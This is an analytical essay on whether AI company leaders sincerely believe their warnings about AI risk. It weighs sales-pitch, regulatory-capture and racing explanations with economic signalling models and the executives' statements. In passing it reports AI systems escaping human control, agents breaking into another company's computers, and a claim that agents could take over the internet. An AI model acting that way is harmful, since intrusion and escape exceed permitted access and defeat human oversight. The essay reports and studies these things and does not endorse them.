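| The danger is negligible, but warnings help the company | Deception |

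All of these are criticisms, so a defender of the argument could replace "reckless or dishonest" with "reckless, negligent or misleading". That change helps the argument, but negligence and carelessness with words are less serious charges and may justify milder controls.

Companies are harder to fit into the argument than individuals, because they employ people who disagree. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes a New Yorker account of a presentation that Page Hedley gave to OpenAI's executives soon after Amodei, who then worked there, hired him as an ethics adviser in 2017. Hedley outlined how the company might avert a catastrophic arms race, perhaps through a coalition of AI laboratories. He recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. This is one person's recollection, but a company could plausibly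 contain both attitudes at once. If OpenAI did, it would be misleading to say that it "believed" or "didn't believe" in the danger. The company could also be both reckless and dishonest, if its researchers thought a system was dangerous while its sales staff told customers it was safe.

### Whether believers would stop

Skeptics often argue that the leaders of AI companies must not believe their product might kill everyone, because people who really believed that would stop making it, and the companies haven't stopped. Baker (2026), in *The Big Whine*, compares the companies to a fertilizer company that announces that its product is a carcinogen and keeps shipping it. Baker says that if executives are as concerned as they claim, the obvious solution is to "shut the company down". *The rhetoric of ruin* (2026), a blog post, imagines an airline chief executive who tells passengers that any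 plane might fall out of the sky, and asks "why are they still selling tickets?"

The philosopher Émile Torres raised the same question in a 2024 Salon article, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. One of Torres's examples is Elon Musk, who signed an open letter in early 2023 calling for a six-month pause on advanced AI and announced a new AI company four months later.

The argument's weak premise is that developers who believed their own claims about the danger would stop. Some have, including Coxon, who wrote in a resignation post that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly" (reproduced in Osterhout 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). But Hubinger, who agreed about the danger, remains at Anthropic. Two people with similar fears can disagree about whether leaving would help. People also do things they sincerely believe are dangerous because they enjoy them,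 as many smokers do, or because the pay is good.

Continuing to build AI does not prove that developers disbelieve their own warnings, though it may be some evidence of this if people who don't believe in the danger are more likely to carry on than people who do. Even proof that executives disbelieve the warnings would only remove their testimony from the case for AI risk.

### The reply that someone worse would build it

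Developers usually answer that stopping would do no good, because a less careful rival would take their place. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "middle way", in which it builds carefully, succeeds commercially and so pushes other companies to compete on safety. In a commentary on that essay, Downes (2026) quotes Anthropic, at second hand, as saying that a pause by a single laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without bringing about wider deliberation.

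More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a similar point in a July 2026 petition, citing "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains their position with a standard example from game theory. Suppose two laboratories would both rather slow down together than race. Each still does better by racing, whether the other races or slows down, so both race and end up with the outcome they like less. Someone in this position could keep racing while being entirely sincere about the danger.

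Alexander points out that Amodei was already talking about the danger of an arms race on a podcast in 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, so he did not invent this worry to excuse Anthropic. But four years later, he helped found Anthropic, another competitor.

Torres's main objection is that people who feared AGI did more than anyone to start the race that they now say they cannot leave. DeepMind, now part of Google, got early money from Peter Thiel after its founders spoke in 2010 at a conference Yudkowsky had co-founded on the promises and perils of AGI. Torres compares these people to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then says, "The only way to avoid drowning is to make me captain." The comparison is a little unfair to those who joined later, since a race can be real no matter who started it. But it shows that "someone else will build it" can become true partly because so many people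 act on it.

The reply also can't excuse every company that gives it. Continuing to develop AI makes sense only for a company whose likely replacement would be worse. If several companies each say that their rivals are less careful, the least careful of them is wrong.

*A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a different objection, which is that governments would surely take notice if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it thought its product might cause human extinction. How much this matters depends on the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if a careful company stays in the race, and 12 percent if it leaves and a worse one replaces it. On those figures it should stay. But suppose its departure might also shock governments into controls that would cut the chance to 2 percent.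 If the probability of that is 10 percent, leaving makes the overall chance of catastrophe 11 percent (90 percent of 12, plus 10 percent of 2), so the company should still stay. At 20 percent, leaving and staying carry the same 10 percent chance of catastrophe, so the company should leave if the probability of such controls is any higher.

So the case for staying depends partly on a guess about politics, and the people making that guess stand to become extremely rich if they stay. Their guess may be right, but outsiders have good reason to want someone else to check it.

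Competing companies can still take some precautions on their own. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in the summer of 2026 after internal tests could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Stanciuc calls this the first time a major laboratory voluntarily held back a model over such a risk, though delaying one model is a much smaller sacrifice than shutting down.

Even if the reply succeeds, it supports outside control. If companies cannot slow down alone because their rivals would overtake them, they need someone to make them all slow down together. The employees who signed the petition drew this conclusion and asked Washington to back an international system for pacing AI development. Their argument counts against Sanders's request that individual companies stop, but it helps his case for legislation. The nonprofits suing the companies deny that competition is an excuse at all.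 *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) quotes them as saying that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

### Whether it is reckless to go on

Surgeons knowingly expose people to danger every day, but this isn't reckless, because their patients consent and the surgery is for their benefit. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) gives an example with neither justification. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Nearly anyone would refuse, although 1 percent is far lower than the figures Amodei and Hubinger have given for the risk from AI.

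An AI executive could object that AI offers much more than five minutes. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. That is a serious consideration, so the taxi example alone doesn't prove the charge. But the taxi driver at least asks the passengers first. AI companies have not asked the billions of people who would share the danger, many of whom might prefer to wait longer for the cures.

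In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He says the odds depend on how developers train their systems, what safeguards they add and whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei is surely right that care can reduce the danger, but the danger that matters is whatever remains after the company has taken all its precautions. A skilled driver who could halve the chance of a fatal crash, to 0.5 percent, still shouldn't jump the bridge.

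Amodei also accepts that "building it too fast is reckless", and says that companies must now slow down. So he and the critics agree that some ways of building AI would be reckless, but disagree about whether Anthropic's way is one of them.

### The change in what "risk" means

The conclusion that "AI is a serious risk either way" uses "risk" for two different things. If developers are right about the danger, AI could kill people on a huge scale or escape human control. If they are exaggerating, the risk is that people will trust faulty products or lose money on them. This second risk may be serious, but the harm from, for example, a hospital's bad diagnostic program is not a step toward human extinction.

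Critics of the industry often make this kind of shift openly. Baker thinks extinction is possible but much less likely than, for example, an AI system scrambling a bank's records or taking over a city's traffic lights. If the executives' warnings reflect a real fear, Baker says, it is probably fear of the lawsuits that would follow such a disaster. Scherer thinks the main danger is a financial crash. Companies have borrowed heavily to build data centers, and many of the loans come due within a few years, so even if AI transforms the economy, a crash could happen if that takes longer than investors expect. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, considers the companies' damage to the environment a greater threat than rogue AI.

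Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, shows the value of asking which risk a writer is denying. Bode calls the claim that software will cause a mass extinction "completely unsubstantiated" and considers the companies "wildly unethical". But he also says that people could very well use AI agents to develop new biological weapons or dismantle a power grid, and many people who worry about catastrophic risk have such uses in mind. Bode and the researchers he mocks disagree less about whether AI is dangerous than about whether it might turn on humanity by itself.

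The change in the meaning of "risk" matters because different dangers call for different measures. If AI could escape human control, governments might need to limit how powerful it gets. If companies are overstating what their products can do, rules about advertising, testing and liability would be more useful. A ban on superintelligence would not help patients whose hospital relies on a bad diagnostic program. Rules requiring honest advertising would still let a company build a system that it truthfully described as uncontrollable. "Outside control" can be ambiguous in the same way as "risk", since people may agree that it is warranted while imagining different laws.

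### The version that survives

A weaker argument avoids most of these problems by asking whether the companies' claims are true instead of whether anyone believes them:

1. AI companies say that their systems are very capable and could be very dangerous, and outsiders cannot check much of this for themselves.
2. To the extent that the claims are true, the companies are exposing people to grave danger without their consent.
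3. To the extent that the claims are false, people may rely on systems that don't work as described.
4. Independent testers with access to the systems could find out which claims are true, and the harm that this would prevent justifies the cost.
5. So the companies should not be the only judges of what their systems can do and whether they are safe.

This version doesn't depend on what Altman or Amodei really thinks, and it allows for claims that are partly true. It doesn't accuse anyone of lying or recklessness, and it doesn't use "risk" in two senses. Karpf (2026) reaches a similar position in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Karpf wants readers to take it "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power". Amodei might accept much of this. The principles for legislation in the November essay, which Mowshowitz reviews one by one, include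 outside testing and auditing, and evaluators inside the companies who have the same access as employees.

The fourth step is the most open to attack. Bode argues that public interest regulators in the United States no longer function, in which case giving them the job might achieve little. Baker expects new regulation to come with generous subsidies for the industry. These are good reasons to make testers independent of the companies and give them enough money and legal authority to do the work, but weaker reasons to leave everything to the companies, which have an even larger stake in the results.

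This argument is not enough to justify a pause or a ban. Someone who thinks nobody is close to building superintelligence could accept all five steps and still see no point in prohibiting it.

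## What economic theory says about warnings that also sell

Whether companies would warn about AI even if it were safe depends on how a warning would help or hurt them. Critics say warnings are good for business, while defenders say they are bad for it. Economists have modeled what an audience can learn from a speaker who stands to gain or lose from what they say.

### The sales pitch

A claim that an AI system is dangerous can also be a claim that it is capable, because the abilities that would let it take down a power grid, such as planning and writing code, are abilities that customers pay for. Carmakers have no such reason to advertise danger. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines Ford publishing a slick report on its concern that its F-150 pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers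 exist. The report would be absurd because a tendency to catch fire only makes a truck worse.

Serazio allows that the danger from AI may be real, and says that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising": "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar stock market listings, on a business model that Serazio calls speculative. Investors will pay that much only if they expect future systems to be far more powerful than today's, and a warning about extinction implies that they will be. The caption to Seymour's essay in Jacobin describes a technology that could destroy us all as one "worth sinking a massive share of society's resources into".

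Warnings also bring free publicity. In an essay for the news site Zeteo, Marx argues that stories of AI agents escaping generate press and impress potential investors. Jones points out that most companies would pay a lot for a tenth of the coverage. Marx (2026) writes in *The media has the AI threat all wrong* that the coverage makes the products "appear far more capable than they are in practice".

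Fear of AI has also been a direct reason to fund AI companies. Seymour (2026) recalls in *The extinction pitch*, a reprint of the Jacobin essay, that such fears helped justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind. Investors who think someone will build superintelligence anyway may fund a careful company to build it first. This is a better argument than the one about emails, because it explains why a company would raise money with a warning when it could simply boast.

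The argument about emails overlooks that many of the warnings are about AI systems that stop doing what their owners want, and nobody wants an office assistant like that. Serazio's own research on more than seventy AI commercials found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, and some of the commercials suggest letting AI organize a book club or write a child's fan letter. If companies choose such cozy messages when they pay to reach customers, talk about extinction probably works as marketing mostly with investors and the press.

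### Rules that burden rivals

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Alexander calls it the most popular cynical explanation of the warnings, but rejects that explanation. In the version Alexander describes, companies hope to persuade governments that only a few large, well-connected developers can be trusted with AI, and that everyone else should be banned from building it.

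Jones suspects something milder, legislation that raises costs to hinder rivals. Suppose a new rule requires a $50 million audit of every advanced system. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.25% of it on one audit, while a start-up with $25 million in revenue would have to close. The large company gains if losing the competitor is worth more to it than the audit costs. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, a 2025 article in AI & Society argues that AI safety rules are especially vulnerable to this kind of exploitation by powerful incumbents.

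The plan has two weaknesses. It wouldn't shut out OpenAI's most threatening rivals, companies like Anthropic and Google, because they can also afford audits. And a company that frightens legislators can't control what they do next. Suppose a warning has a 30 percent chance of producing licensing rules worth $10 billion to the company, and some chance of producing a ban that would cost it $100 billion. The expected gain from licensing is $3 billion, so the warning pays only if the chance of a ban is below 3 percent. A company pursuing capture should therefore describe a danger serious enough to justify licenses but not a ban, and "more than a 10 percent chance that everyone dies" seems badly suited to that purpose.

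### Whether warnings hurt business

Defenders of the companies reply that a danger people believed in would bring bans, lawsuits and lost customers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares the warnings to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Researchers may use such figures to express enormous uncertainty, but people outside the laboratories increasingly take them as safety warnings.

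Some of them have responded as the defenders would expect. The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* states one natural conclusion. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, cites the reports of danger as a reason to "regulate aggressively". Sanders used executives' admissions to argue for a ban on superintelligence, and the nonprofits that sued the companies in November quoted the companies' own warnings against them.

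Against this, Seymour points out that apocalyptic claims haven't hurt the companies' valuations, and cites internal reports that put Anthropic's worth at $965 billion. The warnings haven't ruined Anthropic, then, but they may not have helped it either. Its value could have grown for other reasons, such as better products, and might have grown faster without the warnings. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists whether AI companies benefit from attention to existential risk among the issues that divide people in the field, and nobody seems to have measured the net effect since.

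A warning's effect on the company that gives it probably depends on how far people believe it. The company benefits if investors believe that AI will be powerful and nobody believes in the danger enough to act. Executives had some reason to expect this after March 2023, when Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others called for a moratorium on more powerful systems. Serazio notes that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed instead. By late 2026, with a bill in Congress and lawsuits under way, the same warnings were riskier for companies. Alexander's description of the supposed corporate plots as "incredibly dumb" is therefore more persuasive about warnings given now than about those from 2023.

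### Cheap talk

An executive who tells an interviewer that AI could kill everyone may lose nothing by saying so, and nobody can check the claim. Economists call such statements cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much cheap talk can convey when the speaker and the listener want somewhat different things.

In their model, applied to AI, a company knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely beforehand. It sends a message to a listener, who then decides how much money and attention to give AI, on the same scale. The listener wants the response to match the danger, while the company wants it to be 10 points higher.

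A company can't credibly report the exact level of danger. If the listener believed its reports, a company that knew the danger was 40 would say 50. If the listener learned to subtract 10, the company would add 20.

Vague reports can be credible. Suppose the company says "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above 30. The listener responds with the middle of the reported range, which is 15 or 65. A company that knows the danger is exactly 30 would like a response of 40, which is 25 points from both, so either message suits it equally. At any other level of danger, it prefers the response to the true message. It therefore has no reason to lie, and the listener learns which range the danger is in.

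As the company's interests move further from the listener's, "high" covers more of the scale, so the listener learns less from hearing it. Once the gap reaches 25 points, the listener learns nothing from any message. Even with a smaller gap, there is always another possible outcome in which listeners ignore everything the company says, so the company has no reason to choose its words carefully.

Jones complains about the round numbers in forecasts of extinction. On this model, when a speaker gains from alarm, listeners can take even a precise percentage to mean "high" at most. If the gain is very large, as the sales-pitch argument claims, they may learn nothing from the percentage.

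If warnings hurt business, a company might want the response to be 10 points lower than the danger. It would then say "high" only when the danger was above 70, and the listener would respond with 85 instead of 65. So how strongly an audience should respond to a warning depends a good deal on whether warnings help or hurt business, which is disputed.

AI companies speak to several audiences at once, which can make their warnings more credible. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that a public statement can be credible even when a private one to either audience would not be. A company might tell investors in private that its systems are frighteningly powerful whether or not they are. If legislators are also listening, exaggeration could bring unwanted rules, so the company has more reason to give the warning only when it fears an accident enough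 to accept those rules.

All of this assumes that the company knows how dangerous AI is. Nobody knows how likely AI is to cause extinction, so even a company with no reason to mislead could only report its best guess.

### Costly signals

People often believe a speaker who has given something up. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when this makes sense. In Spence's example, employers can see which applicants have a degree but not which are more productive. If studying is easier for productive people, employers can pay graduates a premium that makes a degree worthwhile only for them. The degree then identifies productive workers even if the course taught them nothing.

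An expensive signal is credible only if it costs more for people who lack the quality it is meant to show than for people who have it. Suppose that delaying a new AI system would cost any company $500 million in sales and earn it $300 million worth of public goodwill. A company that thinks the system is safe would lose $200 million by delaying, so it launches. A company that fears an accident, and expects the delay to save it $400 million in damage, gains $200 million by waiting. An observer who sees the delay can infer that the company believes the system is dangerous.

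If the goodwill were worth $600 million, both companies would delay and the observer would learn nothing. The same problem arises with safety research that also makes a product more reliable, because a company might fund it just to improve sales.

A warning is a costly signal only if it exposes the company to losses it would not risk unless it believed the warning. Warnings are therefore weaker evidence of sincerity if critics can show that they attract investors, and stronger evidence if defenders can show that they invite bans.

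A costly signal is evidence of what someone believes, but it doesn't show where the belief came from. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before receiving equity. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepts that Coxon seems sincere, but says Coxon belonged to a network of people worried about AI before joining either company. If so, giving up the equity is good evidence of conviction but much weaker evidence that Coxon saw something alarming at work.

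### Disclosure of facts that others can check

Companies can also publish evidence that is hard to fake, such as a test that outsiders can repeat, but they can choose to withhold it. Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that withholding evidence may not help them.

Suppose that AI companies' systems have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that customers want safe systems. If customers assumed that a company that didn't publish its score had the average score of 50, every company above 50 would publish. Customers would then realize that the remaining companies scored between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so companies above 25 would publish as well. This would continue until only the worst company had nothing to gain by publishing, and customers would assume that any company that didn't publish had the lowest score.

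The result holds only if publishing costs nothing and customers know both that the company has a score and which scores it would like them to see. These conditions often don't hold for AI companies. A company that never ran a test has no result to hide, and outsiders may not be able to tell it from one that ran the test and disliked the result. This gives companies a reason not to look for bad news. A rule requiring the test would remove that reason.

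It may also be unclear which results a company would want to hide. Customers and regulators like to see that a system can't break into computers, but if the critics are right, investors may be impressed by one that can. A company that stays silent about a hacking test could then be hiding a dangerous system from regulators or a disappointing one from investors, depending on which group it cares about most.

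The model is more helpful when a company has said that its system is dangerous but declines to publish evidence it could easily share. The audience should then suspect that the evidence is weaker than the claim, unless the company has a good reason for secrecy, such as an unfixed software flaw. Jones objects that the people who issue the warnings are also secretive about their data and don't, or can't, show how their systems work.

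### When a warning tips off a rival

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models warnings that protect the public but also reveal progress to a competitor.

A laboratory knows whether its research is advanced and whether a test has produced evidence of a dangerous capability. It can't invent evidence, but if it has some, it can either publish a warning, at some loss to itself, or stay silent. A warning lets defenders take precautions, such as fixing software, which makes an accident less likely. A rival sees whether there is a warning and decides whether to speed up its own research. Speeding up makes an accident more likely. It is more attractive to the rival if the first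 laboratory is advanced but still close enough to catch, and less attractive if the hazard is real. A rival's speeding up hurts an advanced laboratory most, because it has a lead to lose.

Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a warning is evidence of progress even if it doesn't mention any. In Ding's numerical example, the rival initially sees a 22 percent chance that the laboratory is advanced, and a warning raises this to 60 percent. It would rise to 70 percent if laboratories had to publish every dangerous finding, but advanced laboratories withhold them more often because they fear pursuit. With a moderate reward for reporting, 18 percent of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28 percent of less advanced laboratories with one.

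The rival doesn't always speed up after a warning. If it did, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that most warnings would come from laboratories not worth chasing. A bigger reward for warning leads more of the advanced laboratories to warn, and the rival responds by speeding up more often.

Sincerity matters here in an unexpected way. If a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, it will speak only when the precautions do more good than the rival's haste does harm. Ding proves that such warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident. An outside reward, such as a subsidy or publicity, removes that guarantee, because a laboratory may then warn even when the warning makes an accident more likely. These are the results in Ding's example, with the reward in invented units:

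| Outside reward for warning | Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 (the safest level) | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

A small reward for warning improves safety, because a laboratory otherwise ignores the harm an accident would do to others and so warns too rarely, but a large reward does more harm than good. Every warning in the table is true, so showing that a company warned for the publicity would give a critic reason to worry about the warning's effects but not to doubt the hazard.

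Ding also considers letting laboratories report to defenders in confidence. With this option, at a reward of 3.25, the chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning falls from 61 to 8 percent, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

The model shows what could happen, but there is little evidence that it does. Ding says public records can't establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. But OpenAI has reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere, so news of progress can spur a rival. The model's assumption that nobody can fake a warning is more restrictive. It fits a report of software flaws that others can confirm, but not an estimate of the chance of extinction, which is much closer to what economists call cheap talk.

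### What each explanation predicts

The critics and defenders disagree about motives that nobody can observe directly, but different motives should lead to different behavior. The table covers four possible motives. "Sales pitch" and "regulatory capture" refer here to deliberate strategies by people who don't much fear the danger. "Mixed motives" includes the case, which Seymour and Serazio think possible, where employees believe the warnings and the company also profits from them.

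Private statements are especially useful evidence, because someone who warns only to impress investors has little reason to repeat the warning to colleagues who know better. Mixed motives are the hardest to rule out, since they are compatible with almost any single act. But if a developer's motives are mixed, its concern about safety can be expected to give way when it threatens the company's survival or competitive position.

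| Hypothesis | Who warns | When | At what cost | What they say in private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere alarm | Company staff, people who have left, and experts with nothing to sell | Before there was money in it, and after worrying results, even at awkward times | They keep warning when it loses them business, and support rules that bind themselves | The same warnings, or stronger ones |
| Sales pitch | Mainly executives of companies that need investment or attention | Around product launches, funding rounds and share sales | They stop if warnings start to drive away investors or customers | Little fear of AI, and talk of publicity |
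| Regulatory capture | Mainly the largest companies, while smaller rivals object | When legislators are drafting rules | They accept costs that fall harder on rivals, and oppose bans and broad liability | Talk of competitors and market share |
| Mixed motives | Researchers and executives, with more alarm among the researchers | Early on, but more loudly when it also helps the company | They accept delays and expense, but not the loss of the company or its lead | Real worry, alongside talk of money and winning |

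## What developers' words and conduct show about their beliefs

Much of the evidence about whether AI developers believe their own warnings is public, partly because OpenAI's founders went to court. It supports different conclusions about different people.

### Warnings before the companies existed

Warnings that machines could escape human control predate today's AI companies by decades, which rules out the belief, held by some people, that AI executives invented the danger to promote their products. In a 1951 lecture Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

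In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, Katja Grace describes going to stay with people near San Francisco who worried about AI in 2009, before any of today's leading AI companies existed. There seemed to be about twenty of them locally, and Grace, who was not yet convinced, argued with them for a few months. DeepMind started in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. By 2016 Grace was leading a survey of AI experts, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was already 5 percent.

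The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that the idea that concerns about AI risk are a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false" because they go back decades. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product. He thinks most of them are frightened of what they are a few years from building and would like someone to stop the race. But he also thinks they want to make "tons of money", and that a few would be happy to see AI replace humanity.

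One of Grace's readers fairly objected that companies might be using the idea as hype even though nobody had invented it for that purpose. The history is better evidence about particular founders, because someone who talked about the danger before they had anything to sell probably believed in it at the time. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was the number one risk for this century. DeepMind had no products then, but it did have an investor, Peter Thiel, who had also given money to Yudkowsky's institute.

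Amodei says his work on AI's risks began in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. The paper he co-wrote that year was about accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to. The paper is good evidence that he cared about safety early on, but not that he already feared human extinction.

Another reader suggested that people who think AI will be a very big deal are more likely to found an AI company. That would explain why the leaders of several companies talk about extinction, even if none of them is pretending. Benthall (2026) is irritated by the whole discussion but agrees, in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, that fear of such outcomes helped motivate many of the founders. But if the founders picked up this fear from the same few people, their agreement is weaker evidence that it is justified.

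### What they said in private

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. The case, which went to trial in 2026, made many of the founders' emails public.

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. The email sounds sincerely alarmed, and Altman wasn't writing for the public. But he wanted Musk's support, and Musk was very rich and had said the year before that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman would therefore have had good reason to send the same email even if he didn't fear AI at all.

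An email from September 2017 is better evidence. OpenAI needed more money, and Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk and Altman for himself and Greg Brockman. They said that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so it would be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

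Sutskever and Brockman risked losing their main donor by sending this email, so they probably meant it. It shows that they expected AGI to give enormous power to whoever controlled it. It is weaker evidence that they feared extinction, since the dictator they had in mind was a person. In private notes from the same year, which also came out in the lawsuit, Brockman asked what would get him to $1 billion. Similarly, Page Hedley remembers him repeatedly asking how the company could raise money and win. Wanting to be a billionaire is compatible with worrying about a dictatorship.

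Insiders have also described what executives say in private. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (Lovely, 2024) quotes an employee of a leading AI company who had discussed extinction with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and found that the concern was usually genuine. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, Coxon wrote in September 2026 that executives tone down what they tell journalists and admit in private that they are afraid. These are only two people's impressions, and both were already sympathetic to the worry. Still, they are the opposite of what one would expect if executives frightened the public with claims they dismissed in private.

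### How the warnings changed over time

Altman has said very different things about extinction over the years. Lovely traces his statements up to 2024, and later ones make his beliefs even harder to judge.

| Date | What Altman said | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Altman would soon seek Musk's backing for a new laboratory |
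| May 2023 | AI could go "quite wrong", and the government should license powerful systems | ChatGPT was a huge success, and Congress was considering rules |
| November 2023 | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | OpenAI was becoming a large business |
| September 2024 | An essay on AI's future with no mention of extinction | OpenAI was raising billions of dollars, and California's governor was deciding whether to sign a safety bill |
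| April 2026 | Anthropic's warning about its new model was "fear-based marketing" | A rival was getting the attention |
| September 2026 | Agreed with Amodei that AI development must slow down | OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares |

The 2023 entry comes from a Senate hearing at which Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman's 2015 sentence aloud and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered with his views on jobs. Later in the hearing, when another witness pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear, he said it was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". Someone using extinction to advertise would be very unlikely to miss such an opportunity. Two weeks later, Altman signed the statement calling extinction risk from AI a "global priority". *What will actually cause AI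 to ‘kill all humans’* (Geudens, 2026) cites both the statement and the testimony to show that Coxon is hardly alone.

Altman may have sincerely changed his mind because ChatGPT's good behavior reassured him, although Lovely thinks it would be a grave mistake to infer from this that anyone could control a superintelligence. But Altman sounded less worried as AI became more capable and legislators came closer to regulating it. Lovely attributes this to pressure from investors and lawyers and, above all, to the prospect of regulation. Altman's public statements do seem to have followed OpenAI's circumstances more closely than the evidence about AI. The change in his tone also counts against the view that warnings about AI are a sales pitch, because he was playing the danger down while OpenAI was raising record sums.

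Amodei's emphasis has changed too. In October 2024, while Anthropic was raising money, he published a 14,000-word essay about how wonderful the world could be with AI, partly to shed his reputation as a "doomer". In January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he warned in another long essay of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage. By September he was calling for a slowdown.

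Other people can examine the reasons Amodei gives for his latest change of position. He says that pausing AI made little sense in 2023, because the systems that existed then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares studying those weak systems to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thinks that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over the whole internet. These claims may be wrong, but they would explain why he changed his mind when he did.

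CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. He is accusing AI companies of false reassurance, whereas most critics accuse them of exaggerating the risks.

### Companies that play the danger down

If warnings about extinction helped sell AI, companies with a lot of AI to sell should give them often. In December 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, Lovely found that Musk was the only current leader of a big technology firm who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told a journalist that AI was no different from how microwaves work. Nvidia's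 value had risen about eightfold in two years, so it evidently didn't need warnings about extinction to attract investors.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, seems to have thought the warnings were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone them down, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

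Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with Microsoft, Apple and Amazon doesn't settle whether the warnings are a sales pitch. OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors that they were about to build a superintelligence, while Microsoft, Apple and Amazon don't have to because they already make enormous profits from other things. Critics who call the warnings a sales pitch can therefore reasonably expect them mainly from companies that need capital.

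Other start-ups are a fairer comparison. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, also needed investors, but he dismissed talk of AGI as close to religion. So a start-up could raise money without making frightening claims about AI. Mistral has raised far less than OpenAI or Anthropic, though this could have many causes, including the quality of its models.

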